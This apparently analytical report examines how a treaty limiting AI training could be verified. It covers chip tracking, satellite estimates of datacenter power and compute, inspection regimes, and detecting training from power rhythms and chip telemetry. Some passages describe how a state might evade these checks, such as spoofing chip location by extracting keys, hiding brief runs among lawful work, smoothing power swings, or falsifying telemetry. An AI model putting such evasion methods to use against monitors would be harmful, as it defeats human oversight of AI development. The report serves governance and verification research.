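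Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. A model makes many attempts at a task, which is inference, and a training step then adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. If one datacenter runs the attempts and another adjusts the weights, the first has arguably done no training, even though the new model could not exist without those attempts. A rule that allowed all inference would let the first datacenter continue unless its drafters made an exception for this case.

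The drafters could make training easier to distinguish from inference by regulating the wiring. Scher and Thiergart describe halls divided into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links out of it. The slow links could carry the text of questions and answers but not the corrections that chips exchange during training. They think operators could do this with small changes to existing technology, and inspectors could check it without seeing any code. If a treaty required this layout at every inference site, building a hall with fast links throughout would itself break the rule, and the layout would be evidence of the violation, much as the fuel channels at al-Kibar showed what the building was. But the verifier would have to go inside to see the links, and better methods of training across slow connections would weaken the restriction.

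Another approach is to shift the burden of proof to the operator. MIRI explains that, under Article VII of the draft, a facility must shut down if the monitors cannot confirm that its chips are doing only permitted work. The verifier would need to show only that the operator of a monitored datacenter could not rule out that a forbidden model had been trained there, without proving that one had.

### A limit on what models can do

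Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit the abilities of trained models, because those abilities make a model dangerous. They limit computation instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. A limit on abilities would be the hardest of these rules to apply to a newly found datacenter. Even a full record of a run of 10^25 FLOP would not show whether the run broke the rule. A weather model of that size might be harmless, and a smaller run with better methods might produce something dangerous.

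The verifier would need the model itself, which may be on a disk in another country, and a way to test it. Scher and Thiergart list three difficulties: confirming that the inspectors have the right model, protecting both sides' secrets, and designing tests that measure what they should. A state could hand over a weaker model than the one it meant to use. One remedy is to run the test in a protected part of the chip that runs only code both sides have approved, and to confirm that the model tested there has the same weights as the one in ordinary use. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could resist tampering by a well-resourced state, and describe the science of testing models as still at an early stage.

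The MIRI draft contains one rule about AI abilities. Article I forbids states from developing superintelligence, which Article II defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test a model against that definition, so in practice the verifier would rely on the draft's limits on chips, computation and research.

### Tracking chips instead of buildings

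All these rules depend on knowing where the chips are. Scher and Thiergart argue that a verifier should locate them mainly by tracking them from the factory, rather than by searching for secret datacenters. Hidden buildings may be hard to find, and a state could spread its training over many small ones. Chips are also closer to what the treaty regulates, and few companies make them. MIRI points out that Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the machines TSMC uses to make them.

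Chip tracking begins with a count, either at the factory or through a state's own report and an inspection. Inspectors then install cameras to check that the chips are not moved. Later, the chips could report their positions by exchanging signals with servers around the world. The time each reply takes limits how far the chip can be from the server. The method depends on a secret key inside the chip, and a state that extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that robust versions of this method would take two to five years to develop.

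A count of chips would make an undeclared datacenter easier to interpret. If 40,000 chips have disappeared from the records and the new building has cooling for about that many, each fact supports the other. If no chips are missing, the building may hold something else, or the records may have a gap. Older chips are an obvious gap because operators installed them before anyone started counting. Scher and colleagues insist on finding these too, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total.

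New chip factories could create another gap in verification. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy while it tried to develop its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thought China was probably many years behind. If it catches up, a verifier who watches only today's suppliers will miss a growing share of the world's chips.

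Buildings still matter because satellites can photograph them without the owner's permission, while counting chips requires access to factories and datacenters. Scher and Thiergart would monitor both buildings and chips. Even a perfect chip count would not show what the chips had computed.

### What binds states now

None of the AI agreements that governments announced in the autumn of 2026 limits training or obliges a state to declare a datacenter. The United States and China, which would have to lead a treaty like MIRI's, have so far agreed mainly to talk. According to China's commerce ministry, they held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks that September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow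 Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which describe the dialogue's purpose as an exchange of views on risks and benefits.

Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and set up the channel for serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards he said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

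The incident channel is the closest of these to verification, but it would carry warnings about accidents and attacks, such as an AI system breaking into computers in the other country. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology analyst Paul Triolo says each government would first need a domestic system requiring companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September summit's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship could allow.

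The United Nations has been discussing weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. On 21 November, states meeting in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). Even a strong accord would govern weapons, not the training of models. The United States also restricts chip sales, and on 16 November it tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in datacenters abroad. Those are one country's trade rules, and they give nobody a right to inspect a datacenter in China.

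MIRI proposes that states work toward its draft in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for certain purposes, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would track chips within their own borders. They would then open secure lines between senior officials and notify each other of major training runs. After those two stages, they would negotiate limits that each could verify. The incident channel resembles part of the second stage, but neither government has promised to give notice of training runs.

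*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain the development of advanced AI in ways that independent auditors can check. That may be true of companies that cooperate, but auditors cannot visit a site they don't know about. If a satellite photographed an unknown hall of 100,000 AI chips today, the state that owned it would not have broken any international duty by failing to declare it. Other governments could ask what it was for, and the owner could decline to answer.

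## Work out what the site could do, and which lawful uses fit it

If the owner of an unexplained datacenter won't say what it is for, a verifier outside the site can still estimate how large a training run it could have completed. She can also compare how well each lawful use fits the evidence with how well prohibited training does, as the IAEA did when it considered whether a building in Syria was a missile workshop or a reactor.

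### From pictures to power

Analysts start with the equipment around the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the guide to its database of large AI datacenters, describes three features that together distinguish such a site from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, beside the building or on its roof; a row of backup generators, usually diesel, along one side; and a nearby substation, where power arrives from the grid. American substations are outdoors, but Chinese ones are often inside a plain rectangular building, with only the cables visible.

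The cooling equipment usually gives the best estimate of power. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to convert counts of units and fans into megawatts. For one building at Google's datacenter in Omaha, which has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, the model predicts 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which works out at about 212 megawatts.

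The towers also remove heat from power supplies and lights, so the computers' own electricity use, called IT power, is a little less than this. Epoch AI assumes that a Google site's total power is at most 1.2 times its IT power, which puts the IT power of the Omaha building between about 175 and 210 megawatts.

Where local governments publish their records, analysts can check the result against other evidence. American operators normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application lists the generators' number and power. Operators often install enough generators to run the whole site, although the largest AI datacenters increasingly have far fewer. For the Stargate site that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI estimated the power of each building from six sources, including company statements, the cooling equipment and the chips. The estimates ranged from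 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

Epoch AI works out a datacenter's IT power largely by counting fans, and estimates that 80% of its figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The errors would probably be larger at a secret site. Epoch AI adjusted its model to fit sites where it already had a good idea of the IT power, so the model probably does less well elsewhere. Manufacturers' specifications would allow a cooling unit's true capacity to be double or half the prediction, depending on how the operator runs it. A secret site also has no published permits or company statements to check the pictures against.

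Analysts can also misidentify the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated a power of 1.5 gigawatts, about ten times that of a building at Abilene. It noticed because the figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, but it might have missed a twofold error. Analysts could also underestimate a site, since Amazon's standard datacenters have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

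A verifier has to persuade other governments, which may want to repeat her work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its method but not detailed instructions for reading the images, while the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its own model to companies. Baker and colleagues count satellite images among the less robust supplements to their main layers of verification.

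### From power to computation

Suppose the pictures suggest that the computers in the undeclared hall draw 100 megawatts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the power needed for one H100 at 1,453 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment but not cooling. The hall could power about 69,000 H100s. If 100 megawatts were instead the supply to the whole site, cooling included, it could power only about 53,000.

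Training never reaches an H100's full speed of 990 trillion operations a second, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data or one another. Meta reported reaching about 40% of full speed when it trained its Llama 3 models, and a competent operator might do about as well. At that rate, the 69,000 chips would perform about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP a day. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, they would pass the 10^22 threshold, above which a run needs approval, in six minutes and the 10^24 limit in about ten hours. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take a little over four days, one of 10^26 about six weeks, and one the size of Grok 4's about seven months.

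The answer also depends on which chips the site uses. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's newer GB200 needs 2,090 watts and does the work of 2.53 H100s, while chips from other makers often do less with the same power. The figures in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a page on a site in Inner Mongolia that uses Huawei's Ascend chips, imply fewer than 500 H100-equivalents per megawatt. The table applies these figures to a hall with 100 megawatts of IT power, again at 40% of full speed.

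| Chips in the hall | H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 69,000 | 10 hours | 42 days |
| Nvidia GB200 | 121,000 | 6 hours | 24 days |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 75,000 | 9 hours | 39 days |
| Huawei Ascend, as at Horinger | 48,000 | 15 hours | 61 days |

Epoch AI usually infers the type of chip from the owner and the date. It keeps estimates of which companies have bought which chips, and assumes that a new hall holds what its owner was buying three months before it opened. A verifier who doesn't know the owner cannot do this. If she knows which country the hall is in, she can guess from the chips the owner could buy legally, but that guess could be wrong if the chips were smuggled.

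The times above also depend on how a treaty counts FLOP. They assume that the chips compute with 16-bit numbers, but Epoch AI believes that most leading developers now train mainly with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. If the treaty counted each 8-bit operation as a full FLOP, the same hall could reach every limit in about half the time.

The factor of 1.4 in the power estimate and the uncertainty about the chips together give a range of roughly 34,000 to 170,000 H100-equivalents. Even the smallest figure is enough to reach a limit of 10^24 FLOP within a day, so the range matters mainly if the verifier suspects a larger run. Suppose the cooling fans started turning five months ago and she wants to know whether the hall could have trained a model the size of Grok 4 since then. That would take about four months with GB200 chips and about ten with Ascend chips. If she learned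 that the hall held Ascend chips, she could rule out a run of that size at this site alone, but the site could still have contributed to a run spread over several sites.

For most limits that researchers have proposed, the calculation will show only that a large site could have broken the rule.

### How much AI computing goes to training

AI chips are normally used for inference as well as training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its computing in 2025 about equally between inference and research and development (R&D), which includes training. In 2024, a larger share went to R&D.

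Anthropic uses a smaller share for its customers. It filed to go public on 26 October 2026, and the filing reported $8.95 billion of spending on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that at most 27% of this paid for serving customers, down from at most 44% a year earlier. At least 66% went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its model Claude. These are shares of spending, not chip-hours. Anthropic's own use of Claude is inference, so the share that went to training is smaller than 66%.

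Epoch AI found that even within R&D, the long run that produces a finished model uses a minority of the computing at OpenAI and at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Most of the rest goes to experiments, many of which are smaller training runs.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that five leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. If all five gave two-thirds of their computing to R&D, and half of that to final training runs, those runs would account for about a sixth of the world total. The true share for these five developers' runs is probably lower, though other companies also train models.

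Outside these five, nobody has good figures. The market research firm Futurum (2026) estimates that spending on inference overtook spending on training in 2025, but its figures cover only part of the market and measure spending, not computation.

A large AI hall picked at random is therefore more likely to be doing something other than a very large training run. The figures are weaker evidence that an undeclared hall is being used lawfully, because they describe companies operating openly and the undeclared hall was not chosen at random. A limit as low as 10^24 FLOP would also catch many runs that companies now regard as experiments, so a hall used mainly for research would probably break it several times a month.

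### Explanations that the pictures can test

A government might say that the hall stores tax records or runs office software. Ordinary racks draw about a tenth as much power as AI racks, so 100 megawatts of them would need around ten times the space. That claim would not be credible for a compact building surrounded by chillers. At Horinger, builders cleared land for three zones at the same time, and Epoch AI could later tell them apart because two had enough cooling for AI chips and the third did not.

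The same test does not rule out secret government work that uses AI. An intelligence agency might run models that translate intercepted calls or search photographs for vehicles. That is inference, which a treaty that limits only training would allow. Both the agency and a state hiding a prohibited training run would want fences, guards and no publicity.

Most large cryptocurrency mines use specialised chips that can only compute the currency's puzzles, so they can't train an AI model. A power cut costs a mine only the income from those hours, so its owner has little reason to pay for backup generators. A long row of generators therefore suggests that a site is not a mine. The absence of generators is weaker evidence that it is one, because operators of the largest AI sites now install fewer generators, and a training run can resume from saved weights after a power cut. Some mining companies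 have also converted their sites to AI, so a building's history may mislead the verifier.

The hall may also be idle. Satellite images can often show whether it is, at least on the day they were taken. Epoch AI judged that Horinger's first building was running in June 2025 partly because some of its cooling tower fans showed coloured streaks, which moving blades produce because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment. In March 2026, Epoch AI saw water vapour above the first building's towers. A second building had towers but no visible vapour, and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch AI concluded that it was not yet running at full capacity. By May the fans were turning and cars were parked outside.

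Idle chips are common. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which between 12 and 16 million were running, because installation takes months. A state's claim that its hall has not opened yet is therefore believable, and the verifier can test it by looking for heat over the following weeks. If the fans are turning, the chips are probably running, but almost any job would need the cooling. If the fans are still, the hall may be unfinished or a run may have ended.

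Scientific simulation is harder to confirm or rule out from satellite images. Weather forecasts and nuclear weapons research have traditionally needed 64-bit arithmetic. An H100 can do this reasonably fast, but many chips designed only for AI do it poorly or not at all. A list of the site's chips would therefore be useful evidence, but a satellite can't provide one. Power use gives a hint. El Capitan, a supercomputer at an American weapons laboratory and one of the most powerful scientific machines ever built, draws about 30 megawatts. A simulation centre that drew three times as much power would be surprising, though not impossible for a rich state with a weapons programme. Civilian centres also tend to leave a public record, because scientists compete for time on the machines and publish their results, but weapons laboratories publish much less.

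### Explanations that depend on customers

Many AI chips run the recommendation systems that select which posts and advertisements people see. According to Epoch AI, some industry analysts estimated in mid-2025 that these systems used 50–60% of Meta's AI chips. An owner using chips this way would have a platform with a very large number of users and a business selling advertisements, which would be hard to keep secret. If the owner of the undeclared hall has no such platform, this use does not explain the hall.

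The owner's explanation for a datacenter could describe a use that the rule in question forbids. For example, Meta trains large models on thousands of chips to make its recommendations. A treaty might forbid this training if it banned all large training, or all training above 10^24 FLOP without an exception for recommendation models.

The owner might say that it rents the chips to others. This is common. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning computing went to its cloud division in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. If the owner does rent them out, it should have customers, contracts and probably advertising. But the verifier could know who rents the chips without knowing what they are used for. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, xAI's datacenter in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. The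 site would go from serving one AI developer to serving another, and an analyst could not see the change from above. A state could similarly rent a hall to a company it owns, which could then train a forbidden model.

Serving an AI model to users is the most plausible lawful use. Good internet links and a location near users are nearly useless as signs of it, even though such a site would seem to need the links to receive users' questions and the location to answer them quickly. This use also seems to predict backup power, because customers notice interruptions.

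Text uses very little network bandwidth. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that the world's 3.4 million GB200 and newer GB300 chips could write between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second when running Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model that anyone can download. A token is a fragment of text, about four characters long in English, and the higher figure is for short requests. A 100-megawatt hall would hold about 48,000 GB200s, or 1.4% of the total, so it could write between 7 million and 280 million tokens a second.

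At the higher figure, Epoch AI assumes that users send eight tokens for each one they receive, which makes total traffic about 2.5 billion tokens, or roughly 80 gigabits, a second. Formatting and encryption would increase this, perhaps several times over, but a single optical fibre can carry far more. A training site might have the same cable to bring in data or to serve its staff. Pictures and video need bigger links, so an unusually large connection would be some evidence that the site handles them for users, but it could also point to training shared with another site.

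Distance matters just as little for a chatbot. A signal takes about a hundredth of a second to travel 1,000 kilometres through fibre and back, which delays the start of an answer but doesn't slow the tokens that follow. That delay is shorter than the gap between tokens at 35 a second, the minimum speed Epoch AI assumes users expect. An operator can therefore put a serving site wherever power is cheap, as it would a training site. Backup power is slightly more informative than location, because an interruption does more harm to a service than to a training run, but many training sites have generators too.

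The customers themselves are much better evidence. An owner who claims to serve the public should be able to point to an app or website, and analysts can test it and estimate its traffic. It is hard to keep faking enough users to keep a large hall busy. The lack of outside customers proves less, because a company or an army may run models entirely for its own staff.

Even real customers do not rule out forbidden training. Al-Kibar was different because the building was either a reactor or a missile workshop, so the IAEA could treat the two as alternatives. A datacenter can serve millions of people and also train a model. In the example with 69,000 H100s, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about ten hours, or 1.4% of a month. An operator could serve customers for the rest of the month, and all the signs of lawful use would be genuine.

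Operators commonly train models and serve users at the same site. In a filing quoted by Tom's Hardware, Anthropic describes its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Demand for a chatbot also rises and falls during the day, so an operator could use spare chips for training at night.

### When size is evidence: Fordow

In one case, governments treated the size of a secret nuclear site as evidence of its purpose. In September 2009 the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran had been building an underground enrichment plant at Fordow, near the city of Qom. Iran had told the IAEA about it only a few days earlier. An enrichment plant uses fast-spinning cylinders called centrifuges to raise the share of uranium atoms that split easily. Fuel for most power stations needs a share of 3–5%, and a bomb about 90%.

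Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges. The centrifuges Iran had at the time could each do about one unit of enrichment work a year, and a large power reactor needs roughly 100,000 units a year. The plant would have needed more than 30 years to make one year's fuel for a single reactor, but it could have made enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb in a year or two. President Barack Obama said the plant's size and configuration were inconsistent with a peaceful programme.

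Iran answered that Fordow was a reserve, so that enrichment could continue if someone bombed its main plant at Natanz. That explains why Fordow was underground better than why it was so small. Two years later Iran moved production of 20% enriched uranium there, saying the uranium would fuel a research reactor, which needs far less enrichment work than a power station. The plant's size was therefore good evidence that it wasn't for making power station fuel, but much weaker evidence that it had no civilian use.

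The argument worked as well as it did because a power reactor needs a known amount of fuel. Lawful uses of AI chips have no such minimum, and no datacenter size suits only forbidden training. A single rack can serve a chatbot to a small company, and a service with hundreds of millions of users can fill several of the largest datacenters. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks average about 160 megawatts of IT power, so a 100-megawatt hall would be smaller than average.

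A small country can have a large datacenter. Epoch AI's list includes two large sites in the Malaysian state of Johor. Even if a country's own population could not use all of a site's capacity, a verifier would have to allow for foreign customers, who may be anywhere with a network connection.

Once the owner makes a specific claim about a site's use, the site's capacity may still not match it. Suppose a government says that its 100-megawatt hall runs an assistant for 20,000 officials. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's employees, among the heaviest users known, each used about a million output tokens a day. At that rate, the hall could serve about 600,000 people, even if every request came with a very long document, which slows the chips most. The officials would use about 3% of the hall's capacity.

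The verifier could then reasonably ask what the other 97% was for. The owner might say it was built for future demand, which would be hard to dismiss. Epoch AI estimates that world demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year. If the officials' use grew as fast, they would fill the hall in about a year and a half. They might also be using a larger model than Kimi K2.6, and a larger model needs more computing per token. The mismatch would be stronger evidence if the hall ran at full power for years while its stated users needed only a small part of it. Satellites can detect full-power operation because it requires full cooling.

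The Fordow case suggests first asking the owner what the hall is for, then deciding whether its size is suspicious. Almost any hall can fit some lawful use, but far fewer will fit the one the owner names. A state that understood this might give a vague answer, such as "commercial cloud services". A treaty could reduce this problem by requiring declarations to describe the expected users and workloads in some detail.

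### Known sites with unknown work

Horinger, a site that nobody is hiding, is an example of what careful outside analysis can establish. Epoch AI can date the construction of individual buildings there to within weeks. In November 2026, it estimated that the site had 170 megawatts of IT power and about 81,000 H100-equivalents, and it expects about 141,000 by early 2028. On the assumptions above, the site could already perform 10^24 FLOP in about nine hours and 10^26 in about 36 days.

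Epoch AI identifies Huawei as the owner of the chips but does not identify who uses them. The chips might be serving Huawei's cloud customers, training models for Huawei or another Chinese developer, or doing all of these. The images fit each possibility equally well. If a treaty were in force, a verifier could use the analysts' file on Horinger to decide where to send inspectors and roughly how many chips to expect, but she would have no grounds in it for an accusation about training.

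The same difficulty arises in the United States. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists the site at 237 megawatts of IT power and about 199,000 H100-equivalents, and names Google's AI laboratory DeepMind as the likely user, but marks that identification "speculative". Epoch AI's estimate of DeepMind's share of all Google's AI computing ranges from about a third to two-thirds, even though Google publishes accounts and its executives discuss with investors how it divides its chips.

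Outsiders also still miss many large sites. In December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Most of the rest is probably in smaller or more obscure datacenters whose owners haven't tried to hide them. Until a treaty requires states to submit a register, a large AI hall's absence from the public lists is better evidence that the lists are incomplete than that its owner is hiding it.

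## Measure what the chips are doing while they run

To learn what a hall of AI chips is doing, a verifier needs instruments near the chips, or at least on the cables that feed them. The best places for those instruments are on the owner's property, so what she can learn depends first on what a treaty lets her demand.

### What inspectors may demand

The IAEA's standard agreement with a member of the NPT provides for routine visits to declared nuclear sites. If the agency considers a state's information and explanations inadequate, it can ask for a special inspection, which may take inspectors to places the state never declared. The state has to agree to the visit. If it refuses, the Board of Governors can call the access essential and urgent and report the state to the UN Security Council. In February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection in North Korea, which refused and announced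 the next month that it was leaving the NPT. The agency did not ask for a special inspection in Syria during the years it was trying to get back to al-Kibar.

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors a stronger right. Any member can request a challenge inspection of any place on another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused state may not refuse it. The convention's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. No member requested one in the first 25 years after the convention took effect in 1997.

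The convention's timetable would be too slow for a datacenter. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country, and it can then take up to 108 hours to let the team into the site. The inspection lasts at most 84 hours unless the state agrees to more. Traces of a nerve agent can survive the delay before entry in drains and soil. But a hall with 69,000 H100s needs only about ten hours for a training run of 10^24 FLOP, so it could finish one and go back to answering users' questions before inspectors entered.

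Treaties also let the inspected state protect its secrets through an arrangement called managed access. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the state may cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers, turn off displays and ask inspectors to choose a sample of buildings instead of entering all of them. It must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. An inspector at a chemical plant can still take a sample from a pipe while the computers are off, but logging off the computers in a datacenter removes most of what she came to observe. An AI treaty would therefore have to state which instruments inspectors may connect and what those instruments may record.

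In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari used a database kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University to compare 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases. In treaties among many states, an international organisation supplied the inspectors 47.4% of the time. Mutual inspections are manageable between two governments but hard to coordinate among hundreds, and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

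One of their examples is a 1987 missile treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. This worked because a missile is too big to leave unseen. But DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, has 671 billion weights that fill only about 1.3 terabytes. A 100-gigabit-per-second line could carry them out of a building in under two minutes.

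Andersson Sundén and colleagues also found that international organisations use remote monitoring, such as the IAEA's cameras and seals, at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspect each other. For AI, they recommend continuous monitoring, with visits to sites where the data look odd. They would have unusual data trigger a challenge inspection automatically, because governments have tended not to accuse a state with a powerful protector.

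An automatic trigger is less useful for finding a hidden hall, because nobody receives the hall's readings. Of the data they list, only power-grid and chip export records would be likely to cover one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) similarly notes that checks on how chips are used apply only to monitored chips and cannot reach secret datacenters. Most of the methods below require someone to find the hall and get inside first.

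A visit without instruments mainly confirms what hardware is there. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes inspectors counting chips, reading serial numbers and comparing both with inventories and export records. It warns that a dishonest owner can stage even this kind of inspection, and cites a 2026 indictment in which US prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections as possible today, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring.

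### Why training leaves a different trace

During a large training run, thousands of chips work in step. *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for a new kind of power supply for AI racks, describes how they all compute, pause to communicate and compute again. They pause because each group of chips has processed a different batch of text and calculated its own corrections to the weights. The groups have to combine these corrections before the next step, so every chip waits for the slowest.

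During AI training, chips alternate between calculating and waiting, and they draw less power while they wait. According to the published measurements that *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* relies on, this cycle repeats about once a second. The chips compute for 55–80% of each cycle and draw about 30% less power for the rest. If one training run filled a hall whose computers draw 100 megawatts, the hall's demand could rise and fall by something like 30 megawatts every second.

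Chips that answer users' questions have no common rhythm. The software adds requests to a batch and removes them at every step, and separate copies of the model work independently, so their ups and downs largely cancel out. Over longer periods, training varies less than inference. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as a fairly steady industrial load hour by hour, because a run keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months. Demand for inference varies with when users send requests and how long the answers are.

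Training and answering questions differ even more in the traffic they create between servers. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates this traffic for DeepSeek-R1. In training, a server has to send and receive a set of corrections to the model's weights at every step. At two bytes for each weight, one set is about 1.3 terabytes, so if a step takes ten seconds, the traffic averages roughly 260 gigabytes a second. A group of 72 chips answering questions with the same model would write at most about 720,000 tokens a second, or 1.4 megabytes. These estimates are rough, but they differ by a factor of more than 100,000.

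Almost all of this traffic stays inside the cluster, so a tap on the cable that leaves the building would miss the difference.

During training, operators also regularly save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that they can resume after a fault. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), a study of AI datacenters and power grids, reports that a site's demand can change by tens to hundreds of megawatts in a second when a job starts or when it enters or leaves a checkpoint. Inside the building, checkpoints appear as large bursts of data sent to storage, each about the same size. These bursts are a useful clue to training, because inference doesn't change the weights and gives operators no reason to keep saving them. Ordinary backups could look similar, however, so the verifier would want to know what the files contained.

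### What the power supply shows from outside

Satellites can't detect the one-second rhythm, because the heat reaches the cooling towers through tonnes of water, which evens out such short changes. The rhythm travels much further through the power grid. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) notes that reports from grid monitoring have linked AI datacenters to oscillations of about one cycle a second. Grid sensors might therefore pick up a very large run without anyone entering the site. But the sensors usually belong to companies in the inspected state, and those companies could withhold the readings.

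An oscillation in the grid may also come from equipment unrelated to AI models. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) describes an oscillation of almost 15 cycles a second that the American power company Dominion recorded in an area full of datacenters. It lasted about two hours, and the owner of one facility there confirmed that its backup power units were the cause.

A meter on the site's own supply would give a cleaner signal. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* tested a method that follows the rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. On real clusters, the rhythm changes when a chip overheats or a link becomes congested. The method detected at least 96% of training runs within five minutes and raised a false alarm on 1% of the periods without one. It needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over half a second or less. With readings averaged over a full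 second, it detected only about a third of the runs. A utility's ordinary billing meter would not work because it typically records use over many minutes.

These results come entirely from simulated power data. The training half of the simulation follows published measurements, but nobody has checked the inference half against a real site. The method also detects only a regular cycle, which lawful work can produce too. For example, an operator might process a large archive of documents in equal batches, or dedicate a group of servers to reading users' prompts.

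A steady power draw does not rule out training either. Datacenter engineers have started to remove power swings of tens of megawatts because grid companies dislike them. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that smoothing software eliminated the pulses on a large training cluster. *EasyRider* would get a similar result with hardware in each rack. If such smoothing becomes standard, a verifier will learn less every year from the meter at the fence and will have to measure closer to the chips.

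### Reading the chips themselves

The chips already measure their own operation. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected nine of these readings once a second from Nvidia chips: how busy the processor and the memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data moving in and out. Collecting the readings does not slow the chip or reveal the model's weights or training data.

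Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop processor to the newest datacenter models, for a total of about 117 chip-hours. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. They used the recordings to train a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories. Using half a minute of readings, it told training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It recognised 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else as training. At that rate, a verifier watching thousands of lawful chips would get many false alarms.

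The paper is inconsistent about what the 98.2% covers: the abstract applies it to the whole collection, including 421 runs of disguised training, but the results section gives it as the score for undisguised work. The method worked well on types of chip it had not been trained on. When Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier without one type of chip and then tested it on that type, accuracy stayed above 99% for all nine types. Their largest machines had eight chips, so they did not test the method at anything close to the scale of a full hall.

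The results also hold only if the readings are genuine, and software under the operator's control reports them. Rahman and Tajdari write that before relying on the readings, a verifier would need a tamper-proof way to read the counters, a signed connection to carry the readings to her, and proof that the monitoring program is the one she approved. Ordinary chips don't have all three. A verifier who copied telemetry from an undeclared hall would have to trust that the owner hadn't falsified it.

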